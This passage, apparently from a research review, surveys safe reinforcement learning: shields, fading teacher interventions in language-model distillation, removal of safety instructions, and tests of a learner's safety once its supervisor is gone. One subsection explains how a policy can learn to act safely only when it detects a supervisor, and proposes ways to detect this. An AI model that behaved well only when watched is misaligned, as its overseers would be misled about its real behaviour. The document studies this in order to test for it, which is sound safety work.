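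The second learner is not given the goal. It gets a large penalty when the robot collides or gets stuck. Otherwise, its penalty is the distance to the nearest obstacle multiplied by the squared difference between the proposed and executed actions. The penalty for the same correction is therefore ten times larger at 2 metres from an obstacle than at 20 centimetres, so the shield learns to interfere mainly when the robot is close to one.

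Dawood and colleagues trained each method for a million steps in three simulated environments, with three runs each. Some methods without a shield had up to 200 collisions. With a conventional shield, the robot had no collisions, but it reached the fewest goals of any method in the two harder environments. With the adjustable shield, it had close to zero collisions and reached more goals. Their main measure, goals divided by collisions, slightly favors the adjustable shield because they count zero collisions as one to avoid dividing by zero.

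This shield adjusts to the robot's surroundings rather than its progress in training, so it is always needed. The learner that steers towards the goal gets no penalty for collisions, since the shield is meant to prevent them. Dawood and colleagues ran both learners and the shield together when they moved to a real robot.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method, which sets the shield's safety margin from its past errors in predicting the robot's next state. Friction or gravity can change between episodes, and the robot is not given the new values. With 99 past errors and an accepted failure rate of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error, so it grows on surfaces where the shield predicts badly.

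Kwon and colleagues also add a term to the training objective that steers the policy away from costly actions, so their learner depends less on the shield than Dawood's does. They keep the shield on during execution because they don't expect training alone to keep the policy safe when conditions change.

A shield can also start with no knowledge and become stricter as accidents accumulate. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Phasic Safety Oriented Policy Optimization*, Dey, Dasgupta and Dey train a classifier on the learner's past actions to predict which actions lead to an unsafe state. If the predicted probability is too high, the shield rejects the action and the learner must choose another. Each accident adds a training example, so the shield mainly prevents the learner from repeating mistakes.

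They use a shield because penalties alone can make the learner too cautious. In a small grid with a volcanic crater next to the shortest path, a learner that has fallen in from one square may avoid that square and take a path twice as long. A shield that blocks only the fatal step lets it find the short path, but the policy then depends on the shield.

To teach the policy what the shield has been blocking, Dey and colleagues train an auxiliary policy on all the data, including the blocked actions, which they penalise. The main policy then imitates the auxiliary policy in states where the shield intervened and keeps its own behaviour elsewhere. They repeat this after every round of data collection. On four simple control tasks, they report fewer failures than with standard algorithms, and similar or faster learning.

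The shields in those tests were very permissive, with thresholds between 0.85 and 1.00, and two of the four tasks used 1.00. The printed algorithm allows any action whose predicted probability of failure is at or below the threshold, so at 1.00 it would never block anything. The accompanying text requires the probability to be strictly below the threshold, so at 1.00 the shield would block only actions it rates as certain to fail.

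### Comparing the two directions

Loosening the limit gives fewer violations during training than tightening it, if the learner can follow the limit at each stage. With a deployment limit of 25, a budget that rises from 10 to 25 in equal steps allows an average of 17.5 per episode, and no stage allows more than deployment does. A limit that falls linearly from 40 to 25 allows an average of 32.5, and nearly every episode may exceed the deployment limit. But no experiment here compares loosening and tightening directly. The Simmer study only raised its budgets, and Shperberg and colleagues explicitly excluded limits that start stricter than deployment.

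Both orders end at the deployment limit, but they fail in different ways. If the limit loosens, a learner that was too cautious at first may not use the extra freedom, which lowers its reward but keeps it within the limit. If the limit tightens, a learner that did well at first may keep its old policy, as on the second RiverGrid map, and then exceed the limit at deployment.

Whether training can start with a strict limit may depend on the smallest safety budget that allows the task to be completed. Simmer assumes that the learner can solve the task at every budget on its list. On the first RiverGrid map, crossing requires a budget of at least five river tiles, so a learner that started with a budget of two could learn only to stay where it is. A designer who had to start with a strict limit there would need another way to show the learner the far bank, such as a guide policy.

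The case for loosening is clearer when the shield will be removed after training. A shield whose threshold rises to 1 blocks nothing by the end, so the learner finishes training under the conditions it will face alone, though it needs enough time there to learn from its mistakes. A shield whose threshold falls is strictest at the end of training. Removing it then is a sudden change, which is safe only if the learner has already stopped proposing the actions the shield would block.

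## Does reducing teacher interventions work for language-model agents?

The learner can also be a language model, which writes text in small units called *tokens* (words or parts of words). When the model works as an *agent*, each turn contains some written reasoning and usually one action, such as running a program or giving the command "open fridge 1". The environment then returns a text description of the result. During training, a larger model can take over some turns, as a guide policy does for a robot. The smaller model, called the student, must later finish tasks alone.

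Much of this work uses *on-policy distillation*. The student attempts a task, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens. Training then reduces the gap between the two models, measured by the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(\text{student} \,\|\, \text{teacher}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{student}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{student}}(x)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(x)}\right]$$

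The divergence is zero when the student and teacher assign the same probabilities to every token, and grows when the student often generates tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. The environment gives no reward, so this training is closer to imitation than to ordinary reinforcement learning.

In long tasks, an early mistake changes what the student sees afterwards. Li, Zheng and colleagues (*On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, 2026) found that the teacher assigned less and less probability to the student's text as an episode went on. They argue that the teacher's corrections are least reliable in these unfamiliar situations, where the student needs them most.

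### Fading the teacher's turns on a schedule

Their method, Guided-OPD, lets the teacher write each turn with probability β. This probability falls from 1 to 0 over the first 80% of training:

$$\beta = \frac{1 + \cos(\pi \xi)}{2}$$

where ξ rises from 0 to 1 during that period. The teacher writes about 96% of turns a tenth of the way through training and half of them at the 40% mark. The student writes every turn in the last fifth.

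Li and colleagues compared this schedule with constant teacher shares and with other ways of fading out the teacher. The student had 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and the teacher had 30 billion. The table averages results over simulated household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. The score counts partial progress and covers only the science and shopping tasks.

| Teacher's share of turns in training | Average score | Tasks completed |
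|---|---|---|
| None | 32.27 | 16.11% |
| Constant 25% | 34.41 | 16.09% |
| Constant 50% | 35.17 | 15.62% |
| Constant 75% | 35.85 | 14.82% |
| Cosine fade | 37.94 | 19.93% |
| Linear fade | 36.12 | 17.01% |
| Exponential fade | 34.44 | 15.79% |

If the teacher's share stays constant, the student loses its teacher all at once when training ends. A larger constant share raised the partial score but lowered the number of completed tasks. Li and colleagues think these students learned to copy the teacher's intermediate steps without learning to recover from their own mistakes.

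The cosine fade did clearly better, but agents trained with the exponential fade, which removes the teacher fastest at the start, completed slightly fewer tasks than agents trained with no teacher turns. No group had a teacher that wrote every turn until it was removed partway through training, so the comparison tests sudden removal only in a mild form.

### Stepping in when the models disagree

A fixed schedule ignores whether the student needs help on a particular turn. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation*, replaced it with a rule based on disagreement, in a method called STI-OPD:

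1. The student writes a complete turn, which the program holds back.
2. For each token, the program divides the teacher's probability by the student's to get a ratio r, and calculates r − 1 − log r.
3. It averages these values over the turn to get a disagreement score s.
4. The teacher intervenes with probability s/(1 + s).
5. If the teacher intervenes, the program discards the student's turn and the teacher writes a new one. The student resumes at the next turn.

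If the teacher gives every token half the student's probability, s is 0.19 and the teacher intervenes 16% of the time. If it gives every token a tenth of the student's probability, s is 1.4 and the teacher intervenes 58% of the time.

The rule responds only to disagreement between the two models. As with EGPO's driving expert, a sensible choice that the teacher would rarely make can therefore trigger an intervention, while a mistake that both models would make usually does not.

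### Learning from the teacher's turns

The KL divergence is an average over tokens the student would write, so the teacher's tokens need a correction. Liu and colleagues multiply each one by an importance weight:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{student tokens}} \log \frac{\pi_{\text{student}}}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}} \;+\; \sum_{\text{teacher tokens}} w \log \frac{\pi_{\text{student}}}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}}\right], \qquad w = \frac{\pi_{\text{student}}}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}}$$

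where N is the total number of tokens. Like SaGui's importance weights, w corrects for who chose the token, but not for the situations that the teacher's earlier turns created.

A token that the student would almost never write has a weight close to zero, so the student learns little directly from the teacher's most unfamiliar choices. The teacher's turns may therefore help mostly by moving the episode into a better situation, where the student can practise. But when Liu and colleagues removed the weights, success fell on all seven measures of the long tasks, by 2 to 12 percentage points.

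### Success rates without the teacher

Liu and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter teacher to train students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, then tested every student without the teacher. The long tasks came from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Each training episode could last up to 30 turns. The table gives the success rates for the larger student.

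| Task | Before training | Distillation without teacher turns | Guided-OPD | STI-OPD | Teacher itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object | 62.5% | 85.5% | 89.4% | 93.7% | 87.5% |
| Move two objects | 1.5% | 38.7% | 53.9% | 69.1% | 66.2% |
| Clean and place an object | 12.9% | 34.7% | 38.0% | 41.2% | 35.5% |
| Heat and place an object | 7.7% | 21.7% | 42.8% | 62.0% | 57.6% |
| Cool and place an object | 3.6% | 47.6% | 51.5% | 56.0% | 46.4% |
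| Examine an object under a lamp | 36.1% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 73.7% | 83.3% |
| ScienceWorld | 6.3% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 27.5% | 26.1% |

The student trained with STI-OPD beat its teacher on six of the seven measures. This is surprising, because the training target is the teacher's own behaviour and contains no information about whether the task succeeded. This may be because reverse KL pushes the student towards the teacher's most likely choices and away from its rarer, often worse ones. The smaller student also improved greatly but stayed below the teacher on every measure.

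The gains were smaller on mathematics, science and programming questions, where the models could use tools and had at most five turns. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the larger student's score rose from 42.9% to 52.2%, while distillation without teacher turns reached 44.5%.

STI-OPD also beat Guided-OPD on ScienceWorld, 24.2% to 13.1%, when both used the same total number of teacher interventions, so its advantage probably did not come simply from using the teacher more. This does not prove that a disagreement rule is better than a schedule, because the two methods also learn differently from the teacher's turns.

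To test the random element of the rule, Liu and colleagues instead had the teacher intervene whenever the score exceeded a fixed threshold. The best of three thresholds reached 23.2% on ScienceWorld, compared with 27.5% for the random rule.

### From several interventions to none

STI-OPD has no withdrawal schedule, but the teacher's share of the text fell during training as the models' outputs became more similar. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with three household tasks that the student encountered twice.

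| Task | Early episode | Later episode |
|---|---|---|
| Put two pens in a desk | 24 turns, 9 by the teacher | 21 turns, none by the teacher |
| Put a cooled bowl on the dining table | 19 turns, 7 by the teacher | 8 turns, none by the teacher |
| Put a cooled apple in the microwave | Teacher had to go to the microwave and open it | Student did this part alone, but the teacher acted twice earlier |

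All six episodes succeeded. In the early bowl episode, the teacher picked up the bowl and went to the fridge, but the student took the bowl back to the table before cooling it and then examined the scene repeatedly. The teacher had to pick up the bowl again and cool it. In the later episode, the student completed the whole sequence in eight valid actions.

The teacher still took two actions in the apple task, so Liu and colleagues claim only that the student learned the microwave part, not that it became fully independent.

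The other two cases also need caution. In the later pen episode, the lowest disagreement score listed is 0.161, and most are between 0.3 and 0.5. Even if every turn had scored 0.161, the teacher would have had only about a 4% chance of staying out of all 21 turns. At a more typical score of 0.35, the chance would be about 0.2%. For the eight-turn bowl episode, the same calculation with its lowest score gives a 13% chance. The student completed both tasks without help, but the fall from nine or seven interventions to none was partly luck, or the result of choosing striking examples.

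The later episodes also came 111 batches after the early ones, a full pass through the training tasks, so the student had already trained on these exact tasks. The success rates in the tests are better evidence that the student can work alone.

### ESI: a language model that supervises a robot

In *ESI* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the language model is the teacher and the student is a robot policy. The teacher, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, chooses the next small task for a simulated two-armed robot, such as "grasp red block". The student, π₀.₅, turns this instruction and camera images into a short series of movements. The teacher reviews the proposed movements and can accept them, change them or take over.

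After each round of 200 episodes, the student trains on movements that worked, including the teacher's corrections and what the student did after regaining control. Nearly half of the candidate examples came from episodes that failed, because a good grasp is useful even if the robot later drops the object.

Cai and colleagues compared the student after three rounds with a baseline in which the same teacher supervised the original robot policy.

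| Measure | Baseline | ESI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 29.68% | 49.41% |
| Times the teacher intervened, per episode | 27.08 | 15.92 |
| Steps the teacher executed, per episode | 187.97 | 100.28 |
| Teacher's share of all steps | 19.26% | 11.12% |

The 19.26% and 11.12% figures come from two finished systems, and the difference between them is not a decline measured over training. ESI also gave the teacher better guidance and the student more specific instructions, so the student's learning accounts for only part of the difference.

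However, it probably accounts for a large part. When Cai and colleagues restored the original policy in ESI and kept the other improvements, the teacher executed 316 steps per episode, compared with about 93 for the full system on the same 100 cases. This comparison is imperfect because the runs with the original policy used a later software version and a fifth of them reached a time limit.

The teacher's share of steps also understates how much the robot depends on the teacher, because GPT-6 Astra still chose the jobs and reviewed the student's movements. Cai and colleagues report no test of the trained robot policy without the teacher, so ESI shows that the student needs fewer corrections, but not that it can finish a task alone.

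The benefit varied by task. Success at copying a sorting sequence rose from 12% to 94%, while success at filling a pen holder fell from 35% to 5%. On an equation-solving task not used in training, ESI completed four of five cases, compared with two for the baseline, and the teacher's share of steps fell from 42% to 22%.

### Fading safety instructions

These three studies measure only whether the agent completes its task, not whether it behaves safely. A failed action in ALFWorld usually produces the reply "Nothing happens". Liu and colleagues note that they did not test environments where actions have irreversible outside effects, which is where a missing supervisor would matter most.

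A designer could in principle apply a similar schedule to safety instructions, including them in every training conversation at first and then in fewer and fewer. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that faded safety instructions this way and then tested the model without them. The search did not cover gradually removing automatic guardrails or human approval. The GPT-2 experiment in Progressive Safeguarded Learning changed the rule during training but had no supervisor to remove.

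The closest study removes a safety instruction in one step, after training. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) trained VibeThinker-3B, a small model that reasons at length before it answers, using an added instruction to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. They left the instruction out of the tests because people who download an open model may not use it.

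This instruction is weaker than a shield because the model can ignore it. It is meant to produce some safe answers to learn from. If a model answers a harmful request unsafely on every attempt, every attempt scores the same and training has nothing to reinforce. Carr and colleagues' shield similarly helped learners find rewards they would otherwise have missed.

In each round, the training method, ESPG, makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, scores their answers, and ESPG moves the model towards the copies that score higher. A further term pulls the model back towards its starting point to preserve its other abilities. On harmful requests, the final answer counts for 75% of the score and the visible reasoning for 25%.

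Latif and colleagues then tested the model on 200 harmful requests, with eight answers to each and no safety instruction. The share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, while accuracy on a mathematics test fell only from 93.0% to 92.5%. When training left out the pull towards the starting point, the unsafe share was 13.8%. It was 15.2% with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, even though training used the same safety instruction. The instruction alone was therefore not enough, although the GRPO run also used different training data.

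Some of the safer behaviour remained after the instruction was removed, but the experiment cannot show how much was lost. Latif and colleagues checked progress with the instruction present, then ran the final test without it and with different requests and text-generation settings. They trained each version only once. Claude Opus 4.8 judged both the training answers and the final test, so part of the improvement may reflect its particular standards.

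## How can one test whether the learner is safe on its own?

While the supervisor is on, a learner that has internalised safety can have the same safety record as one that depends on being corrected. This dependence is a problem only if the engineer plans to remove the supervisor, and some designers accept it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained behind a filter may perform poorly without it, but they keep the filter on. The policy in *FAITH* (2026) gets no safety signal in its reward, because the filter handles safety.

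That engineer can put the learner through three tests, each harder to pass than the one before:

1. The *removal test*: freeze the policy, switch the supervisor off, and count violations in the environment where the learner trained.
2. The *shift test*: do the same after changing the conditions, such as the friction of the floor or the position of obstacles.
3. The *retraining test*: let the learner train further without the supervisor, then count again.

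A robot that always takes the ledge fails the removal test within a few episodes. A robot that takes the detour passes, but it may slip when the detour ices over, or start taking the ledge again during further training.

### How many clean episodes are enough?

If a policy fails with probability p in each episode, it completes n episodes without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

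$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the *rule of three* comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

After 100 episodes without a violation, the true failure rate could still be 3%. Bounding the rate at 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such episodes, or 208 days for one robot if each episode lasts ten minutes. If one violation occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 episodes. Gadipudi and colleagues' robot teams completed 1,800 episodes without a collision, which gives a bound of about 1 in 600 if one treats the episodes as independent trials of a single policy.

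Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, consider how to include prior knowledge in such calculations. An engineer who knows that similar policies failed in 2% of unsupervised episodes should not be reassured by 100 episodes without a failure, since a policy with that failure rate has a 13% chance of producing the same result.

The bound applies only to the trained policy that was tested, not to the training method. If an engineer trains ten policies and all ten turn out safe, as many as 26% of future training runs could still produce an unsafe one. Reducing that figure requires more training runs, not more test episodes.

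Running the same episodes with and without the supervisor gives more information than separate counts of unsafe episodes. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) reports results this way for a filter added to robot policies. In one set of 200 pairs, the filter made 50 unsafe episodes safe and 3 safe episodes unsafe, raising the share of safe episodes by 23.5 percentage points (95% interval 17.5 to 29.5). In a test of a learner about to lose its supervisor, those 50 would be the episodes in which it still needed help.

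An engineer can also collect much of the evidence with the supervisor still in place, before exposing anyone to danger. If the policy is frozen and the supervisor catches every danger, an episode without an intervention counts as an unsupervised one. After 3,000 such episodes in a row, the engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. This estimate is misleading if the policy behaves differently once the supervisor is removed.

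### Small errors in long episodes

If each action a policy takes independently causes a violation with probability q, an episode of T steps contains at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵀ.

| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

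Real errors tend to cluster in a few difficult situations, so fewer episodes fail than in the table at the same average error rate. For the same reason, a million error-free steps from 1,000 episodes are not a million independent trials. The test episodes should be as long as the episodes in real use.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, give a good example of a supervisor hiding a learner's small rate of unsafe actions. They defined certain outcomes in Atari games as catastrophic, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. For the first 4.5 hours, a person blocked every action that was about to cause a catastrophe, and the agent received a penalty for each attempt. The *Blocker*, a classifier trained on the person's decisions, then replaced the person permanently.

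After mastering Pong, the agent still attempted a catastrophic action about once every 100,000 frames, or in roughly one episode in a hundred. No catastrophe occurred, but only because the Blocker caught every attempt.

### Can the policy tell that the supervisor is there?

The learner's observations can reveal that a supervisor is present. A camera may show the person holding the stop button. A policy with a memory of its last few actions may detect that the robot moved more slowly than the policy had proposed. In Zhou and colleagues' work, the student driving policy even receives the teacher's suggested action as an input.

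If the trace was present throughout training, the learner has no data from situations without it, so its behaviour there depends on how its network happens to generalise. If the learner has trained both with and without the trace, the best policy may act differently in the two cases.

Suppose again that the robot loses only 1 point for a fall and earns 7 for the detour. Alone, it should take the ledge, which is worth 7.8. With a supervisor that catches it and deducts 40 points per rescue, the ledge is worth 10 − 40/4 = 0, so it should take the detour. A robot that can tell whether the supervisor is on will learn to take the detour under supervision and the ledge without it. It will need no rescues while supervised, but it will fall in one out of five unsupervised attempts.

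Ordinary reward maximisation is enough to cause this, without any intention to deceive, if the designer switches the supervisor on and off during training and the robot can see the switch. If the designer hides the switch and supervises half of the episodes, the ledge is worth 3.9 on average, so the robot takes the detour every time.

A policy may behave safely only when its observations contain some trace of the supervisor. An engineer can check for this without risking an accident by adding or deleting the trace in recorded observations and comparing the actions the policy would choose. In a simulator, the engineer can also show the trace while the supervisor is off and hide it while the supervisor is on. If the policy's choices follow the trace, it has not internalised the rule, even if it has had few violations. Some traces, such as the history of corrected actions, are hard to fake,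 and for those the only real check is to remove the supervisor and see how the policy behaves.

### Changed conditions

A policy can pass the removal test because it has learned safe behaviour for one robot on one floor. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, studied what happens when the conditions change but the safety rule doesn't. Their simulated half-cheetah had to keep its speed below about 3.2 metres per second while it repeatedly lost and regained a leg. A robot arm had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping a coffee mug in the way.

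In the half-cheetah experiment, violations rose at the start of each new task under every method whose costs were plotted. In the mug experiment, the CPO algorithm had a burst of violations when the task changed from the faucet to the button, and another when the button task returned, despite having already trained on it for two million steps.

None of these learners had a supervisor, so dependence on one can't explain the bursts. A shift test therefore needs to compare the policy with one trained without a supervisor, under the same changed conditions. If both fail equally often, the supervisor didn't cause the failures. The engineer should also record whether the robot does its job. Coursey and colleagues point out that a poor policy usually respects a speed limit because it can't run fast enough to break it.

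### How learned caution fades

Further training is the hardest test because once the learner avoids a danger, that danger stops appearing in its data. If the learner stores its values in a table, the entry for the ledge stays at −12 until the learner goes there again. In a neural network, every update changes parameters that many states share, so training on safe states can slowly raise the estimated value of the ledge. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*.

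In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) built a simple game in which a player on a hill earns more the higher it stands but falls off if it goes too far. The best policy is to climb when below a certain height and step back when above it. A deep Q-network quickly learned to avoid the edge, but with further training it began to climb at every step, and fell off.

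Deep Q-learning trains on a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience. If the buffer holds only the latest million steps, the last record of a fall disappears a million steps after the last fall. Keeping every record only delays the problem, because records of danger become a smaller share of the data. Suppose 10,000 of the first million records show danger and no later ones do. Their share falls from 1% to 0.01% after 100 million steps, and about one in 300 training batches of 32 records then contains any of them.

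*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how the buffer delays forgetting in simulated parking, though the study measured success rather than safety. After a switch from perpendicular to diagonal parking, PPO, which trains only on recent experience, lost its skill at perpendicular parking. Soft actor-critic kept the skill until new data had pushed the old samples out of its buffer. A retraining test for a learner with a buffer must therefore run longer than it takes new data to replace the buffer's contents, or it will end before forgetting can start.

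The comparison group of Saunders and colleagues comes closest to a retraining test after a supervisor is removed. A person first blocked the agent's catastrophic actions. Afterwards nobody blocked them, but each catastrophe brought a large penalty, which in Pong exceeded the agent's best score by 46 points. The agent learned to avoid most catastrophes, but their rate appeared to settle at a low level above zero. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to the agent forgetting how bad catastrophes were and having to cause one now and then to relearn it. If so, a learner that gets no penalty after withdrawal would have even less to remind it that catastrophes are bad.

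### Ways to keep the memory

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, *intrinsic fear*, trains a second network F to predict whether a state will lead to catastrophe within a few steps. Its danger buffer keeps the states that preceded past catastrophes permanently, and supplies half of every training batch. The Q-network then learns towards

$$r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

where λ sets the strength of the fear. In the hill game, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. The method was less decisive in the Atari game Seaquest, where agents earned more reward but lost lives about as often as before.

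Replaying old accidents more often did not help in Lipton and colleagues' tests. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) reports a related experiment in which some episodes restarted from situations that had earlier ended badly. The agent navigated more cautiously, but its average reward did not improve.

Another difficulty is that a learner trained behind a good shield has had no accidents to store. Its designer could fill the danger buffer with blocked actions, but then the fear model would also learn the shield's mistakes. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) use a memory network that stores short image sequences of dangerous behaviour supplied from outside. The network penalises the agent when its situation resembles these sequences, so the agent doesn't need to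 experience the danger first.

Other methods store examples of danger to train the safeguard rather than the learner. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* keeps a separate store of unsafe samples so that its safety predictor retains what it learned from earlier failures as violations become rare. *FAITH* keeps old near-violations for the same reason. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) does something similar for a network that infers the safety rule from examples.

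In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) record every catastrophic action in a table and forbid the agent from repeating it. In a small grid world with lava, their agent never repeated a mistake, while every other algorithm tested repeated at least one within 200 episodes. But the table works as a shield, and if an engineer removed it, the policy underneath might well make the same mistakes again.

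To protect the policy itself, Coursey and colleagues combined a penalty for unsafe behaviour with *elastic weight consolidation*, which penalizes changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. Their method avoided CPO's bursts of violations around the mug, but it completed only 14% of the tasks, compared with 85% for CPO, so some of its safety probably came from doing little.

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) replaces the penalty with a hard limit. The method starts with a safe policy and a list of unsafe actions for each state, and computes a range for every network parameter within which the policy always prefers a safe action. After each training update, the program moves any out-of-range parameter back into its range. In the paper's grid worlds, this kept the policy safe on the original task during further training, while methods that only discouraged change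 lost the safe behaviour.

Anisimov and colleagues call a policy safe if its preferred action is safe in every state where an unsafe action exists, including states it would rarely visit. In a small grid, a program can check every such state, so the rule of three isn't needed. Their guarantee covers only the original task, so it settles the retraining test on that task but not the shift test. They also warn that a shield may hide forgetting instead of preventing it. Behind a permanent shield, a policy could forget everything it had learned about safety while the violation count stayed at zero.

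### Separating the schedule from the penalty

The three tests can show that a learner is safe, but not which part of its training made it safe. Carr and colleagues compared random fading with sudden removal, but the learners in their fading group spent longer under protection and may also have received a penalty. Könighofer and colleagues varied the penalty but always removed the shield in one step. Saunders and colleagues compared blocking plus a penalty with a penalty alone, but did not test blocking without a penalty.

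A better experiment would cross the two factors. In the design below, every learner trains for 5 million steps, 2 million with the supervisor and 3 million without it. The penalty applies only while the supervisor is on.

| Group | When the supervisor is on | Intervention penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden removal | First 2 million steps | No |
| Sudden removal with penalty | First 2 million steps | Yes |
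| Gradual removal | First million steps, then a share that falls evenly from 100% to 0 over 2 million | No |
| Gradual removal with penalty | Same as gradual removal | Yes |
| Shuffled | A random two thirds of the first 3 million steps | No |

Because every group trains for the same number of steps with the supervisor and the same number without it, no group can do better just because it had more protection, more practice alone or more training overall. The experimenter has to equalise steps rather than episodes because a violation ends an episode early.

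Comparing gradual with sudden removal in the two groups without a penalty measures the effect of the schedule alone, and comparing the two sudden-removal groups measures the effect of the penalty alone. The group with both gradual removal and a penalty shows whether the two reinforce each other. The penalty may matter little if the learner already experiences some real consequences during gradual removal, or gradual removal may work only with a penalty. The shuffled group gets the same mixture of supervised and unsupervised practice as the gradual group, but its supervised share does not decline before the final removal. If it does equally well, the mixture matters rather than the order, as Uchendu and colleagues found for guide policies in their grasping tasks.

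The supervisor should be on or off for whole episodes, and the learner's observations should not reveal which. Otherwise, groups that experience both conditions could learn a separate policy for each. Another group trained without a supervisor would show how safe a learner can become on the task. This comparison matters in tasks such as Lunar Lander, where Turchetta and colleagues' unsupervised students still failed in about 8% of tests.

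With 20 training runs per group and 3,000 removal-test episodes per policy, a result with no failures would bound each policy's failure rate at 0.1%, but up to 14% of future runs could still produce an unsafe policy. The experimenter should then give one copy of each policy the shift test and train another copy for at least 5 million more steps without a supervisor or a penalty. Violations during the original training should be counted separately, because a schedule could produce a safe policy by allowing more accidents during training.

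The five groups in the table need a total of 500 million steps before the tests begin. At 20 steps per second, a single physical robot would take about 290 days and spend 60% of that time unprotected. The experiment should therefore be run in a simulator, and the shift test has to include the differences between the simulator and the real robot.

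## When is it safer to keep the supervisor?

An engineer who can keep the supervisor needs a good reason to withdraw it. Withdrawal may cause accidents during training, and a policy that then completes 3,000 unsupervised episodes without a violation may still fail in one episode out of a thousand. A theorem from 2025 shows that a supervisor meeting certain conditions does not limit how well the learner can perform, so one common reason for withdrawing it does not apply in those cases.

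### Safety without a loss of performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* deals with failures that must never happen, rather than costs that must stay within a budget. The theorem relies on three definitions:

- The *safe set* contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever, with certainty. A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour one metre from a wall has not crashed yet, but it is already outside the safe set.
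- A *safe action* is certain to keep the system inside the safe set at the next step.
- A *perfect filter* replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged.

The learner trains in an environment where a perfect filter checks every action. According to the theorem, the learner never fails during training, and any algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in this one. If the designer deploys the trained policy with the same filter, it can earn as much in the long run as the best policy that never fails. The argument has four steps:

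1. Every executed action is safe, so the learner stays in the safe set whatever it proposes.
2. The filter never changes, so the environment and filter together form an ordinary decision process with fixed probabilities. The usual convergence proofs therefore apply, which they don't during a fade.
3. No unsafe action gets through the filter, and the learner can execute any safe action by proposing it. Choosing among all proposals is therefore equivalent to choosing among the safe actions:

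$$\max_{a \in A}\Big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] \Big\} \;=\; \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] \Big\}$$

4. With the same filter at deployment, the policy earns exactly what it earned in training. If it was within ε of the best possible return there, it is within ε of the best safe policy's return.

Here φ(s, a) is the action the filter executes when the learner proposes a, and s′ is the next state. The equality in step 3 means that each state has the same best value in both problems.

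The comparison is only with policies that never fail. Suppose a fall at the junction loses 1 point and the detour earns 7. The ledge is then worth 7.8 on average, but a perfect filter forbids it, so the robot takes the detour and earns 7.

The theorem also covers only the policy and filter together. Suppose the filter replaces the ledge with the original detour, worth 8. The robot then earns 8 whichever route it proposes, so a policy that always proposes the ledge is optimal. With the filter in place, this policy never falls, but without it, the robot falls in one attempt out of five.

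### Conditions that a learned filter may not meet

The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists and does not change over time, that the safe set is not empty, and that every episode starts in it. On a road where another driver could always swerve into the car, no state is certain to be safe, so the safe set is empty and the theorem does not apply.

Exact methods for computing the safe set become impractical beyond about six continuous state variables. The paper's experiments used a simulated car with 40 or 72 observed quantities, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate the safe set and a fallback policy. They built two filters from these networks and ran each five times on two tasks.

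The first filter used the network's estimate of how safe the current state was. It allowed some violations, though fewer than either unfiltered method. The second filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could come almost to a stop. It had no violations. Policies trained with either filter matched or exceeded the returns of the unfiltered methods.

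The second filter worked because a stationary car is safe in these tasks and the simulator could predict the car's motion. An aeroplane can't stop in flight to make itself safe. The violation counts also exclude the training of the safety networks, which took 2 million steps, compared with 100,000 or 150,000 for the policies.

### Learning to work with the filter

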